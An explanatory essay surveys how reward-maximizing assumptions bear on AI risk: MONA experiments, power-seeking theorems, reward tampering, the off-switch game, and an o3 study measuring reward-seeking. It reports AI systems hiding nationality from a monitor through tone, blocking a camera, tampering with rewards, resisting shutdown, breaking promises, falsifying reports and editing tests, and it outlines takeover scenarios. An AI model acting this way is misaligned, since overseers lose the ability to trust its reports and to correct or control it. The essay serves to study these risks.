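In the second setting, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while cash flow predicted it only 70 percent of the time. After ordinary training, the model conveyed nationality through the tone of the rewritten text. It described an English applicant more negatively than a Welsh one with identical finances, and made its decisions accordingly. When trained with MONA, it reached about the best score possible without using nationality.

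A monitor penalized any mention of nationality, but the penalty may have had little to do with this result. When the researchers accidentally reversed it and rewarded such mentions, the model trained in the ordinary way still left out the nationality. They think the model already tended not to mention it.

The third setting was a small grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earned 1 for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 per step. The episode was supposed to end when a camera detected the first box in the hole. An agent with a long enough horizon used one box to block the camera and then pushed in both. An agent trained with MONA pushed in one box and stopped.

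The researchers also varied the horizon in this setting. Unlike a discount factor, their limit gives no weight to rewards beyond a certain step. When the approval was accurate, the agent needed to look only one step ahead. As they added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task, but when the horizon was too long, it blocked the camera again. Even with large errors, some intermediate horizon gave good results.

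Approval based on outcomes can undo the benefit of a short time horizon. In the loan task, the researchers scored each summary by giving it to a fixed copy of the model and checking the copy's decision. The model being trained learned to signal nationality to the copy, even though it was still looking only one step ahead.

MONA reduces performance because the agent can't learn a good long-term strategy that its overseer fails to appreciate. In AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, its 37th move looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that an agent trained with MONA would be unlikely to find such a move. Missing it would have no upside in Go, where the reward is exact, but elsewhere a strategy nobody understands might be either brilliant or a way of cheating. The researchers judged that the lost performance was not worth accepting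 for the systems of 2025, and proposed MONA mainly for much more capable ones.

MONA also does not prevent hacking within a single step, such as writing code that contains the expected test answers. A shorter step is easier to check, but designers may not know how short it needs to be. The experiments with language models had only two steps each, so they are limited evidence about long tasks.

A system trained with a short horizon may still plan ahead. For example, a language model trained to predict one word at a time can write a coherent paragraph. MONA removes one incentive to learn multi-step hacks, but a model might pursue them anyway because of something it learned elsewhere in training.

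## Which AI risk arguments depend on a reward-maximizing agent?

The main AI risk arguments combine four ideas from the MDP in different ways: a fixed goal, a long horizon, optimal action, and a reward that reaches the agent from outside. At least some worries about advanced AI depend on a long horizon, because an agent that counts only the next reward has no reason to gather resources for later. A program acting in the wider world, unlike a Go program, might also be able to reach the sensor or memory that records its reward.

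### Goals that serve other goals

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that even AI systems with harmless goals would need careful design to keep them from doing harm. He expected them to protect themselves and acquire resources. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, added the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Together they give this argument:

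1. An advanced AI will have a final goal and choose actions that it expects to serve that goal.
2. Its intelligence does not guarantee that people would approve of the goal.
3. Survival, resources and keeping the same goal are useful for most final goals.
4. The AI will therefore probably pursue these things, even at people's expense.

For example, an AI whose only goal is to calculate more digits of π could calculate more of them with more computers, and it will calculate fewer if someone switches it off.

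The argument starts from expected utility and doesn't need an MDP. The utility can depend on how the world ends up, without per-step rewards or a discount factor. The argument does need a goal that stays fixed long enough for preparation to be worthwhile.

Critics mostly attack the step from 3 to 4. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow points out that being a billionaire would help him pursue his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because it would take time and he might fail. An AI that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to gather resources first. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin adds that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to promote a goal.

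Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims: that power is useful for many goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it so far that they permanently disempower humanity. Only the third claim implies a catastrophe, and it is much harder to defend than the others. Thorstad finds money useful, for example, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

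Defenders can answer that an AI might not share those other concerns. Thorstad replies that language models understand them well. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up research if its only aim were to cure cancer quickly, and it refused. That answer is weak evidence about what a model would do during a long task, but it does count against the idea that such a system would take the instruction literally out of ignorance.

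Gallow also asked what an ideally rational agent would do if its desires were chosen at random. He found biases toward leaving less to chance, keeping the same desires and having more choices later, but no general bias toward survival or acquiring resources. One reply is that his decision problems include nothing much like acquiring resources, so they can't show whether an agent would do it.

Even the claim that agents would keep the same goal is disputed. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Gallow's finding is compatible with this because it describes only a tendency. Gallow gives an example of an agent that serves its current goal by letting that goal change. The agent wants only to push the left of two buttons as often as possible, but pushing it changes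 the agent's goal to pushing the right button, and pushing the right button changes the goal back.

### When is it best to keep options open?

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turns part of this argument into theorems about MDPs. A small example shows what the discount factor does.

One of the agent's two actions leads immediately to outcome A, which lasts forever. The other leads to a step with no reward, after which the agent chooses B, C or D, which also lasts forever. Each outcome gives a fixed reward per step, and the four rewards are independent and equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1.

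Let a be the reward for A and M the highest of the other three. From the next step on, A is worth a/(1 − γ). Keeping options open is worth γM/(1 − γ), because M arrives one step later. Keeping options open is therefore better when a is less than γM. The chance that a uniform number from 0 to 1 is less than γM is simply γM, and the highest of three such numbers averages 3/4. So

probability that keeping options open is optimal = 0.75γ

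This is more than half only when γ is above 2/3.

| γ | Keeping options open is optimal |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37.5% |
| 2/3 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 67.5% |
| 0.99 | 74.3% |
| Approaching 1 | 75% |

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the average, over possible reward functions, of the best return the agent can get from there. They leave out the reward for the state itself and multiply by (1 − γ)/γ so that the result stays finite as γ approaches 1. In the example, A has a power of 0.5 and the waiting state has a power of 0.75, whatever γ is. Keeping options open therefore always leads to more power, but it usually isn't the best action for an agent with γ = 0.5.

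Even when γ approaches 1, the route to a state with more power can be less likely to be optimal. In an example from the paper, one route leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, but when rewards are random, the route to more power is optimal only a third of the time.

### What the power theorems require

The theorems take any reward function and count the ways of reassigning its rewards to different states, so they do not assume that rewards are uniform. If the rewards for A, B, C and D are all different, there are 24 ways to assign them, and the highest goes to B, C or D in 18. An agent that cares only about the long run will keep its options open in those 18 cases.

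One theorem holds for every γ but requires a strict symmetry: the futures available after one action must include a copy of those available after the other, with the same timing. The example lacks this symmetry because A arrives a step sooner. If A also came after an unrewarded step, keeping options open would be optimal 75 percent of the time for any γ above 0. Turner and colleagues call such symmetries hard to satisfy.

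Their broader theorem covers agents that maximize average reward, which a delay doesn't affect. In simplified form, it compares sets of states or cycles in which an agent can end up. If one set contains a copy of another and the remaining possibilities don't overlap with either, most reward functions favor the larger set at least as much as the smaller. In Pac-Man, dying at once leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities. Most reward functions over the game's states therefore favor staying alive, even if they are unrelated to its usual score.

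Applied to AI, the argument is:

1. The agent follows an optimal policy for a fixed reward function in a finite MDP whose state it can see.
2. It maximizes average reward, or γ is close enough to 1.
3. Shutdown leads to one permanent outcome, while staying on leaves many.
4. The agent's reward function is not one of the minority that favor shutdown.
5. The agent will therefore avoid shutdown if it can.

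Premises 1 and 2 come from the MDP. Premise 4 is about how people design and train AI, so the theorems can't establish it. Turner and colleagues recognize that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but warn that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. They also conjecture that agents with γ near 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They caution that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI will seek power.

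### Counting outcomes

Thorstad objects that even proving that an agent would avoid shutdown would not show that it wants to disempower people. It might keep its options open to help them. His other objections are to the counting.

Suppose designers add "Dreamland", a large group of harmless states that the agent can move among but never leave. If A is shutdown and Dreamland has 96 states in which the agent counts sheep, there are 100 possible lasting outcomes. Dreamland contains the highest reward in 96 percent of reward assignments, so by the same reasoning most agents should go there and stay. That would give designers an easy way to make AI safe. It is more natural to think that a sophisticated agent would see the 96 states as nearly the same and value them alike. But then the number of states in a model, which the shutdown argument also relies on, is a poor guide to what an agent will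 do.

A defender could reasonably say that an AI is likely to care about differences between real-world outcomes but not about differences between dreams about sheep. But that is an assumption about the AI's goals, and the theorems were supposed to hold without one.

Thorstad also doubts that reassigning rewards among outcomes reveals much about a particular agent. He values helping an old lady across the street far above robbing her. Swapping those two values would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he only narrowly avoided becoming one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options greatly increases the number of assignments that favor crime without making him any more likely to commit a crime. Training, like upbringing, doesn't make all possible assignments equally likely. Turner and colleagues note that some assignments may be more likely than others in practice.

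Later work removed the requirement of optimal action. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) covers any decision procedure that can be redirected from one outcome to another by changing a parameter, such as the reward for each outcome. Similar tendencies appear in agents that accept any good enough outcome, agents that pick the best of a few random plans, and even agents that minimize expected utility, because the least attractive outcome is also more likely to be in the larger set of outcomes. The result no longer requires a finite MDP or an observable state, but it is still based on counting parameter settings, not on what training produces.

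Alexander Turner has since criticized the original paper. He still finds the theorems interesting, but considers optimal policies a misleading way to think about AI alignment. He also says the paper strongly reflects the mistaken idea that trained agents try to maximize reward. His criticisms don't affect the mathematics, but they weaken the case for applying it to trained systems.

### Taking control of the reward

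A different group of arguments concerns an agent that can interfere with its own reward. Many of them use AIXI, an idealized reinforcement learner that Marcus Hutter proposed. AIXI considers every computer program that could have produced its observations so far, and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. AIXI then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer could run it exactly. AIXI doesn't need a Markov state because it uses its whole history, but it still aims to maximize reward.

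Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, give agents patterned on AIXI a "delusion box", a device that lets them rewrite their observations before receiving them. The argument for a reinforcement-learning agent is short:

1. The agent maximizes the reward contained in its observations.
2. It can change those observations, and it has learned that this is probably so.
3. It will therefore give itself the maximum reward, whatever happens in the world.

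Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1. Let P be the probability that the box exists, and let r be the average reward the agent expects without using it. Using the box gives an expected reward of at least P. Not using it gives at most Pr + (1 − P), even if the agent would get the full reward when no box exists. The agent will therefore use the box once P is above 1/(2 − r), which is about 67 percent for r = 0.5 and about 91 percent for r = 0.9. This doesn't require a long horizon, because the box gives its reward at the next step.

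An agent can have an incentive to tamper with its observations even without a reward. One with a goal defined by its observations can fake the observations that satisfy it, and one designed to predict its observations can make them predictable. A knowledge-seeking agent is Ring and Orseau's exception, because it learns nothing from observations it has written itself. They conclude that this type may be best suited to general AI. It behaves as designed but isn't necessarily safe, because it may learn most from experiments that harm people.

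The box alone might produce a harmless agent that just collects its maximum reward. But Ring and Orseau also consider a world that can alter the agent's code. If the agent gets the maximum reward while its code is intact and nothing otherwise, maximizing reward means keeping its code intact. They show this for a special case with only one alternative program, which always gives itself zero reward.

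Whether such an agent has a reason to survive also depends on the range of the rewards. AIXI's probabilities can add up to less than 1, and Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the shortfall as its estimate of the chance that it will die. Death then counts as a reward of 0 forever. If ordinary rewards range from 0 to 1, the agent has a reason to stay alive, but subtracting 2 from each of them makes death the best outcome. In an MDP that never ends, the same subtraction would not change the best policy.

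In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard proposes defining utility in terms of the agent's model of the world instead of its observations. An agent that wants a machine repaired then gains nothing from a false report of the repair, as long as its model includes the falsification. This requires an accurate model, but Hibbard replies that agents with inaccurate models will fail in simpler and more serious ways anyway.

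### Does the agent know what its reward is for?

AIXI's designers specify that it maximizes its reward signal. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an advanced agent could arrive at a similar goal by learning:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about what produces its reward and plans ahead using them.
2. Its experience fits the hypothesis that people reward it for improving the world, but also the hypothesis that what counts is the sending of the reward itself.
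3. Finding out which is true by intervening costs little compared with what the agent might gain.
4. The agent will therefore probably intervene, and if this works it will try to secure its control over the reward.

Suppose a program controls the machine that wears out and earns an average of 7.5 per step by doing its job. It could instead write the maximum reward, 10, into the memory that holds its reward. If the memory is what counts, it gains 2.5 at every step from then on. Otherwise it gets nothing for one step and goes back to work, losing 7.5. Let q be the probability it gives to the memory being what counts. The experiment is worthwhile if

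2.5q/(1 − γ) > 7.5(1 − q)

With γ = 0, this requires q to be above 75 percent. With γ = 0.9 the threshold falls to about 23 percent, and with γ = 0.99 to about 3 percent. An agent with a long horizon may therefore try tampering even if it thinks the attempt will probably fail.

The argument's final step is that people could interfere with the agent's control of its reward, and that more resources would make that control more secure. Cohen and Hutter conclude in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, published in The Conversation, that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement-learning agent would probably be incompatible with human survival.

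Of these arguments, this one depends most on the reward-maximizing model. It assumes that the agent treats reward as evidence about its goal, plans over a long horizon, can reach its reward channel, and is skilled enough to overcome human resistance. A critic can reject any of these assumptions. For example, an agent might strongly tend to prefer the explanation of reward that its designers intended, since no observation before the experiment would rule that explanation out either.

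Cohen, Hutter and Osborne discuss remedies that remove different premises, though they have concerns about all of them. Myopia shortens the agent's planning horizon. Imitation learning replaces rewards with examples of what people do. Quantilization chooses at random from the better part of a range of ordinary actions instead of taking the optimal one. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from human behavior.

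*Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues) analyzes when an agent has an incentive to tamper with its reward process. One of its design principles is to make the agent judge future events by its present reward function (RF), which *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* (Everitt, Kumar and Hutter) calls current-RF optimization. Suppose the factory program could rewrite its function to give a reward of 100 for a worn machine. An agent that counts the rewards its future function would give would make the change. An agent that uses its present function would still value a worn machine at 4 per step, so it would leave the function alone.

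This principle removes the incentive to rewrite the reward function, but not necessarily the incentive to deceive the sensors that supply its inputs. It can also create the problem that Omohundro and Bostrom described. If the owner wants to correct a mistake in the function, the agent may have a reason to resist, because it judges the correction by the old function.

### A machine that is unsure of its goal

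*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models a robot built to serve a person's preferences but uncertain what they are. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose its action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose a robot thinks that its plan has a 60 percent chance of being worth 10 to the owner and a 40 percent chance of being worth −10. Being switched off is worth 0. If the owner knows which is true and chooses correctly, the values are:

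| Robot's choice | Plan is good (0.6) | Plan is bad (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the owner | 10 | 0 | 6 |

The robot should wait, because the owner will stop it only when stopping it is better. The robot keeps the off switch working without a separate rule requiring this.

The robot has less reason to wait if the owner makes mistakes. If the owner chooses wrongly with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, which is better than acting at once only if e is below 40 percent. If the robot becomes 95 percent sure that the plan is good, acting is worth 9 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10e, so it should wait only if e is below 5 percent. In this example, the robot should wait only if the owner's chance of error is smaller than the chance that the plan is bad.

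Critics call one version of this the problem of fully updated deference. Once the robot has learned all it can about the owner's preferences, it gains nothing by waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that even a robot that knows those preferences exactly needs an off switch, because the owner may have information the robot lacks and may know that its choice would be disastrous. A robot can also be confident and wrong about the preferences themselves. If a programming error makes it assign zero probability to its plan being bad, it won't wait for an owner who sometimes makes mistakes.

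*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the original paper's assumptions about the robot's beliefs and the person's errors as typically unrealistic. It shows that, whatever those beliefs and errors are, the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the game to people who may not see everything relevant. Even a perfectly rational person might then stop a good plan, and a robot that knows more may do better by not waiting for the person's decision.

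The game has no discount factor and doesn't need a long horizon, but it assumes that the person has consistent preferences and that the robot acts optimally on its beliefs about those preferences. The game gives a good reason to make machines uncertain about their goals, but the incentive to wait is only as reliable as the robot's beliefs.

### Power without rewards or discounting

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) examines how much of the power argument still holds without an MDP. Tarsney uses decision trees in which choices and chance events lead to final outcomes. The agent maximizes expected utility, but only final outcomes have utility, so there are no intermediate rewards and no discount factor γ. To represent ignorance about the agent's goals, he draws the utilities at random without favoring any outcome.

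In Tarsney's account, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes. A random agent is more likely to choose a position that offers everything another does and something more. It is almost certain to choose that position if it expands the agent's possibilities in every direction, as extra money or computing power might. Survival usually gives an agent more power than death, because a surviving agent can still do nothing.

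An agent may also take risks to gain power. Suppose it expects a utility of 0.7 from its present position, 0.8 from a more powerful one, and 0 if it tries to gain that power and fails. It should try if the chance of failure is below one in eight.

In the example with A, B, C and D, keeping options open is now best 75 percent of the time (ignoring ties), regardless of γ. But the agent can still be impatient. If it cares about delay, as in Gallow's milk example, "milk now" and "milk later" are different final outcomes, and someone who knows that the agent prefers milk now shouldn't treat the two as equally likely to have high utility.

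Tarsney thinks the claim about power is partly true but may not predict much. Real choices usually close off some possibilities while opening others, and no general measure of power can rank every pair of options without information about the agent's goals. The prediction is stronger for an agent with a good chance of gaining almost complete power, because that much power is useful for nearly any goal.

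The table shows which features each argument needs.

| Argument | Fixed goal | Long horizon | Optimal action | Reachable reward channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental goals | Yes | Usually | No, but competent planning | No |
| Power theorems | Yes | Yes, without a strict symmetry | In the original version | No |
| Delusion box | Yes | No | Nearly | Yes |
| Intervening in reward | Learned from reward | Yes | Nearly | Yes |
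| Off-switch game | Yes, but unknown to the robot | No | Yes | No |

Without the MDP, the argument about instrumental goals is therefore unchanged, and the power argument holds in a weaker form. The delusion box remains a problem for any agent whose goal is about its own observations. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's conclusion is the most open to doubt, because a system that learns from reward might end up with a goal unrelated to receiving it.

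## Do systems trained on reward try to maximize it?

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument assumes that an advanced agent treats its reward as evidence about what its goal is. Whether real systems do this is partly an empirical question, and the phrase "maximizes reward" makes it harder to answer because people use it for three different claims:

- Training selects for reward. The algorithm changes the system so that actions followed by high reward become more likely.
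- The system behaves as if it were pursuing reward. An observer who assumes that it wants reward can predict what it will do, even in situations that never came up in training.
- The system represents reward, or the grader that assigns it, and acts on its beliefs about what will score well. This is reward-seeking.

The claim about selection is true of any RL method that works, but we can infer little from it about the trained system. For example, the actor that learned to balance a pole keeps balancing it without the critic that predicted failure.

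Good behavior in training doesn't show whether a model is trying to maximize reward, either. Suppose two models learn to write code on tasks where tests determine the reward. One tries to write correct code, while the other works out what the tests check and writes code to pass them. As long as only correct code passes, both earn the same reward, so training favors neither.

### A language model as a decision process

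A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first learns to predict text. Many models then go through RL, in which they attempt tasks and a grader scores the results. The grader may be a program that runs tests or another model trained to predict people's ratings.

| Part of the MDP | Answering a question | Repairing a program with tools |
|---|---|---|
| State | The question and the answer so far | The files, plus the record of commands and results |
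| Action | The next token | The next token, or a whole command |
| Transition | The token joins the text | The computer runs the command and returns a result |
| Reward | A score for the finished answer | A score based on the tests, usually at the end |
| Episode | One answer | One attempt at the repair |

In the question-answering case, the transitions are trivial, because adding a given token to a given text always produces the same longer text. The difficulty is the number of states. With 100,000 possible tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ texts of only ten tokens. The text never gets shorter, so no state repeats within an answer, and the convergence theorem for Q-learning is not useful in practice. A model with tools also can't see everything on the computer, so its task is a partially observable MDP.

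In basic policy-gradient training, each action becomes more or less likely in proportion to the return that follows it. *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, describes a single reward at the end of the episode as standard practice for language models. Without discounting, every token in a successful answer gets the same credit, including the ones that didn't help. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the first of 1,000 tokens would get about 0.004 percent of the final reward, which is a good reason to leave γ at 1.

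Even the episode can be hard to identify. Redwood Research defines it as the set of actions that share a reward with the current action. If a model writes a program and then earns a separate reward for admitting any cheating, the program and the confession belong to different episodes, even if both are in the same conversation.

The most important departure from the textbook is that a language model usually never receives its reward as input. Sutton and Barto's agent receives a reward from its environment after each step. With a language model, the training software uses the reward to adjust the model's weights, and ordinary users later supply no reward. Any beliefs the model has about reward must come from the text it learned to predict, from clues in the task, or from patterns that training has built into it.

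### Turner's argument

Alexander Turner, a co-author of the power theorems, argued in 2022 that reward is not, in general, what a trained system aims at. His argument was about policy-gradient methods that don't use a model of the environment:

1. Reward affects a system by changing its weights, which strengthens the computations that led to the rewarded action.
2. When a robot earns a reward for putting trash in a can, those computations are probably about trash and cans.
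3. Training therefore makes the robot better at dealing with trash, and may give it the goal of putting trash away.
4. If the robot later discovers that a person rewards it by pressing a button, it has no particular reason to press the button itself.

The robot may even have a reason not to press the button, because doing so would strengthen the habit and the robot would then put away less trash.

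Turner disputed the argument that training keeps whatever earns the most reward and so should eventually produce a system that wants reward. By the same reasoning, people should mainly want to pass on their genes, since evolution selected them for that, but most people pursue other things. Selecting for reward also selects for anything that always accompanies it. If an agent earns a reward only for reaching a certain object, and that object is the only red thing around, training selects just as strongly for reaching red things.

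Lauro Langosco and colleagues published a well-known example of this in 2022. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the example. An agent in a video game earned its reward for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run right rather than to look for the coin, and nobody could have noticed this while the coin stayed where it was. Researchers call it goal misgeneralization when a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for something other than what its designers rewarded.

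The coin agent is good evidence that selecting for reward doesn't determine what a system will pursue, but much weaker evidence that a system won't pursue reward. This is because the agent was a small game-playing network with no way to learn what a reward was, while a language model is trained on many descriptions of RL before its own RL training begins.

### Agents that model their reward

Turner's argument is less convincing for agents that plan. AlphaGo's search chose moves largely by their predicted results, so it aimed at what its training had rewarded, though only through legal moves. Turner accepts that AIXI maximizes reward by definition, but doubts that real training leads to anything like it.

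Some critics reply that training without a model can still produce a system that has one. Suppose a program repeatedly chooses between two levers. The left one pays out 80 percent of the time and the right one 20 percent, but the odds occasionally swap. A network with no memory will learn to pull the left lever and, if its weights are fixed after training, will keep pulling it after a swap. A network that remembers its recent payouts can learn to do better.

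A failure on the left is four times as likely if the levers have swapped as if they haven't. A network that initially assigns a 1 percent probability to a swap should therefore change levers after four failures in a row, when the odds of a swap reach 256 to 99. It can do this with its weights fixed because it has learned a procedure for following the reward, although the algorithm that trained it contains no model of the levers.

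This shows that we can't tell from the training method alone whether a system pursues reward. It doesn't show that language models pursue reward, since they seldom see their rewards. But they can see test results and infer how a grader would judge them.

Turner has since conceded part of this. His 2022 argument assumed that a system would learn about reward only after it had acquired other goals. Language models already have the concept of reward when RL starts, so if they happen to reason about it, training can strengthen that reasoning. In December 2025 he wrote that he now thought it more likely that a system would come to pursue reward, but still didn't expect this to happen spontaneously in RL.

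Turner also denied that reward hacking had refuted him. He pointed out that people use the term both for finding an unintended solution, such as writing the expected test answers into a program, and for trying to increase the reward signal for its own sake. He argued that nearly everything researchers had observed was of the first kind. By his count, Claude modified its own reward function in only 8 of about 33,000 trials in an Anthropic experiment designed to lead it toward doing so.

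The distinction between an unintended solution and an attack on the measurement isn't always clear. One model, told to minimize a function's running time, overwrote the timer so that it returned zero, which could be either. Turner said he would be proved wrong by a system that, after ordinary RL, chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward more than 70 percent of the time across varied tasks, and that also tries to influence the reward signal itself.

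### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Researchers can test whether an agent is pursuing the coin or the end of the level by moving the coin. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to graders. The team, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for deception, separated what a model believes its grader rewards from what it believes people want, and observed which one the model followed.

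The simplest way to test whether a model tries to maximize reward would be to describe the grader in the prompt. When a user asked one version of OpenAI's o3 for an odd number, and a note in the prompt indicated that the grader rewarded even ones, the model answered 4. But a capable model may recognize such a note as a test and do what it predicts the testers want to see.

The researchers therefore trained beliefs into two copies of each model, using invented documents that included news articles, company memos and academic papers. One copy's documents might describe a grader that rewards double quotation marks in code and users who prefer single ones, while the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Each copy trained on about 9,200 documents, which described what the grader and the users preferred but never how a model behaved.

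The measure is the difference between the copies:

gap = rate of double quotes when the grader prefers them − rate of double quotes when users prefer them

If the two rates were 70 and 40 percent, the gap would be 30 points in the grader's favor. A model that ignored both preferences would have a gap of about zero, and one that followed users would have a negative gap. For most comparisons the researchers converted the rates to log-odds, a scale on which a rise from 89 to 99 percent is larger than a rise from 50 to 60.

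The researchers needed two opposing preferences because using only one gave misleading results. After one model had learned to please OpenAI's leadership, they taught it that EU law required a certain style of code. The model adopted the style because it concluded that the leadership must support the law.

The main experiment used four versions of o3, saved at different points in a capabilities-focused RL run with no safety training. The researchers compared every pair of four authorities (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law) on three matters of coding style. To do this, they trained 36 copies of each version, then tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

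During RL, the average gap in the grader's favor grew against each of the three other authorities, and the researchers put the probability of that growth at nearly 100 percent in each case. The gaps between the other authorities changed much less. The increase in the grader's favor was clear on short Python problems but uncertain on some other tasks, and in one set of ethical dilemmas the gap between grader and users probably shrank.

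Quotation marks don't affect whether a program works, so the goal of completing the task can't explain these results. The researchers also tested a more serious case, in which the model could get the access it needed only by promising a supervisor never to use a certain editing tool, and could then finish the task only by using that tool.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded completing the task | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
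|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

In each case the documents gave OpenAI's leadership the opposite preference. The late version's 9 percent is more informative than its other figure, because that version broke its promise about as often before learning any of the documents as it did when they described a grader that rewarded completion. Believing that the grader rewarded honesty changed its behavior, even though it also believed that the leadership wanted the task finished. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators, showed a similar pattern.

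### How reliable is the measurement?

The researchers checked their method on models whose preferences they knew. They trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, each to please a different authority: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right authority in nearly every comparison. The exception was the copy trained to please users, which leaned slightly toward the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to weak training, since the original model already favored the grader.

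They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained with RL on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. On one point of style, the average gap in the grader's favor rose from 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 for the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15. None of the documents mentioned editing tests, so learning to cheat seems to have made these models more responsive to graders in general.

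The o3 results could also be explained by later versions recalling the documents more often. Højmark and colleagues repeated the analysis using only answers in which the model correctly recalled a preference, and the average gap still grew. But on the ten sets of tasks they had added to the original four, this filter kept at most 1.1 percent of the early version's answers. They did not test another possible explanation, that a model which gets better at programming associates code more closely with graders than with users or executives. Setting the grader's preferences against Python's official style guide would have been a good way to check.

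The evidence for growth during RL comes from one run of one model family, mostly on short tasks. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in ways nobody measured. If the method found no gap in a new model, that could mean that the model wasn't reward-seeking or that the documents hadn't worked. Højmark and colleagues expect that more capable models may notice that their beliefs were implanted.

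Even so, this is the best evidence so far that RL can produce reward-seeking in a language model. It doesn't meet Turner's test, because the main experiments measured whether models did what they believed the grader liked, not whether they would interfere with the score. The study's definition also counts monitors used after training as graders, and it doesn't distinguish between models that want approval for its own sake and models that use it to get something else.

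Asking models to explain themselves would have been less informative. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the early and late versions of o3 mentioned graders in their written reasoning at almost the same rate, 30 to 32 percent. A model can also think about its grader without writing about it. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. A model may notice its grader without acting on it, but Anthropic found stronger evidence in Claude Fable 5. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behavior changed and its training reward fell.

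### Fitness-seekers

Redwood Research argues that reward is only one of several things that a system like this might pursue. RL strengthens some tendencies and weakens others, and developers then choose which models to release. A system could aim at any stage of this process, and Redwood Research calls systems that do so fitness-seekers. It describes three main types:

- A reward-on-the-episode seeker wants a high reward for its current attempt.
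- A return-on-the-action seeker wants a high return for the action it is taking now and doesn't care how its other actions score.
- A deployment influence seeker wants developers to keep and use it, even if that means giving up reward.

When an episode has a single undiscounted reward at the end, the reward for the episode and the return on each action are the same number, so training can't distinguish the first two types. They differ under a method such as MONA, which gives each step its own approval score. A return-on-the-action seeker would accept a lower total for the episode to get a better score for its current step.

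All three types differ from a schemer, which scores well only because this helps it reach some long-term goal of its own. A schemer has to keep checking whether scoring well still serves that goal. Redwood Research suggests that training might gradually remove this reasoning, because the reasoning never changes the result. This is plausible but unproven, and the o3 study can't test it because its measure can't distinguish schemers from fitness-seekers while a grader is present.

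Redwood Research's later essay *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* explains why fitness-seekers may be safer than schemers. Many would be satisfied with something people could easily provide. Copies of the same model wouldn't necessarily cooperate, since one copy could earn a reward by reporting another. Developers would probably notice early misbehavior, because a system that cares only about the current episode has no reason to wait for a better opportunity.

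The essay nevertheless describes four ways fitness-seekers could contribute to a catastrophe. The most pressing, according to the essay, is work that only looks good. A system that tries to do well only where someone might check could produce safety research with hidden flaws, and developers might rely on it. Fitness-seekers might also acquire more ambitious goals during long use, or accept rewards from someone trying to seize power. Finally, a very capable one might take control itself to ensure it gets what it wants.

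Episode length matters for this last danger. A system that expects its reward after writing one short program has little time to take over anything, but one that treats its whole period of use as a single episode has much more. Redwood Research acknowledges that its analysis is speculative, and warns that training away visible reward-seeking could leave systems that are better at hiding, such as deployment influence seekers.

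### What cheating rates can show

How often models cheat is easier to measure than why they cheat. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker reports how often 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives the lowest and highest rates, and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives several others.

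| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
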